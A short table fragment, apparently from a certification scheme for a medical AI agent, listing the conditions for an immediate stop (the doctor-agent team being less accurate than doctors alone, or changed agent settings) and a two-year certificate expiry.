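| Immediate stop | The team is less accurate than doctors working alone, or the agent's settings differ from those listed |
| Expiry | Two years after issue, or earlier if the certifier withdraws the certificate |
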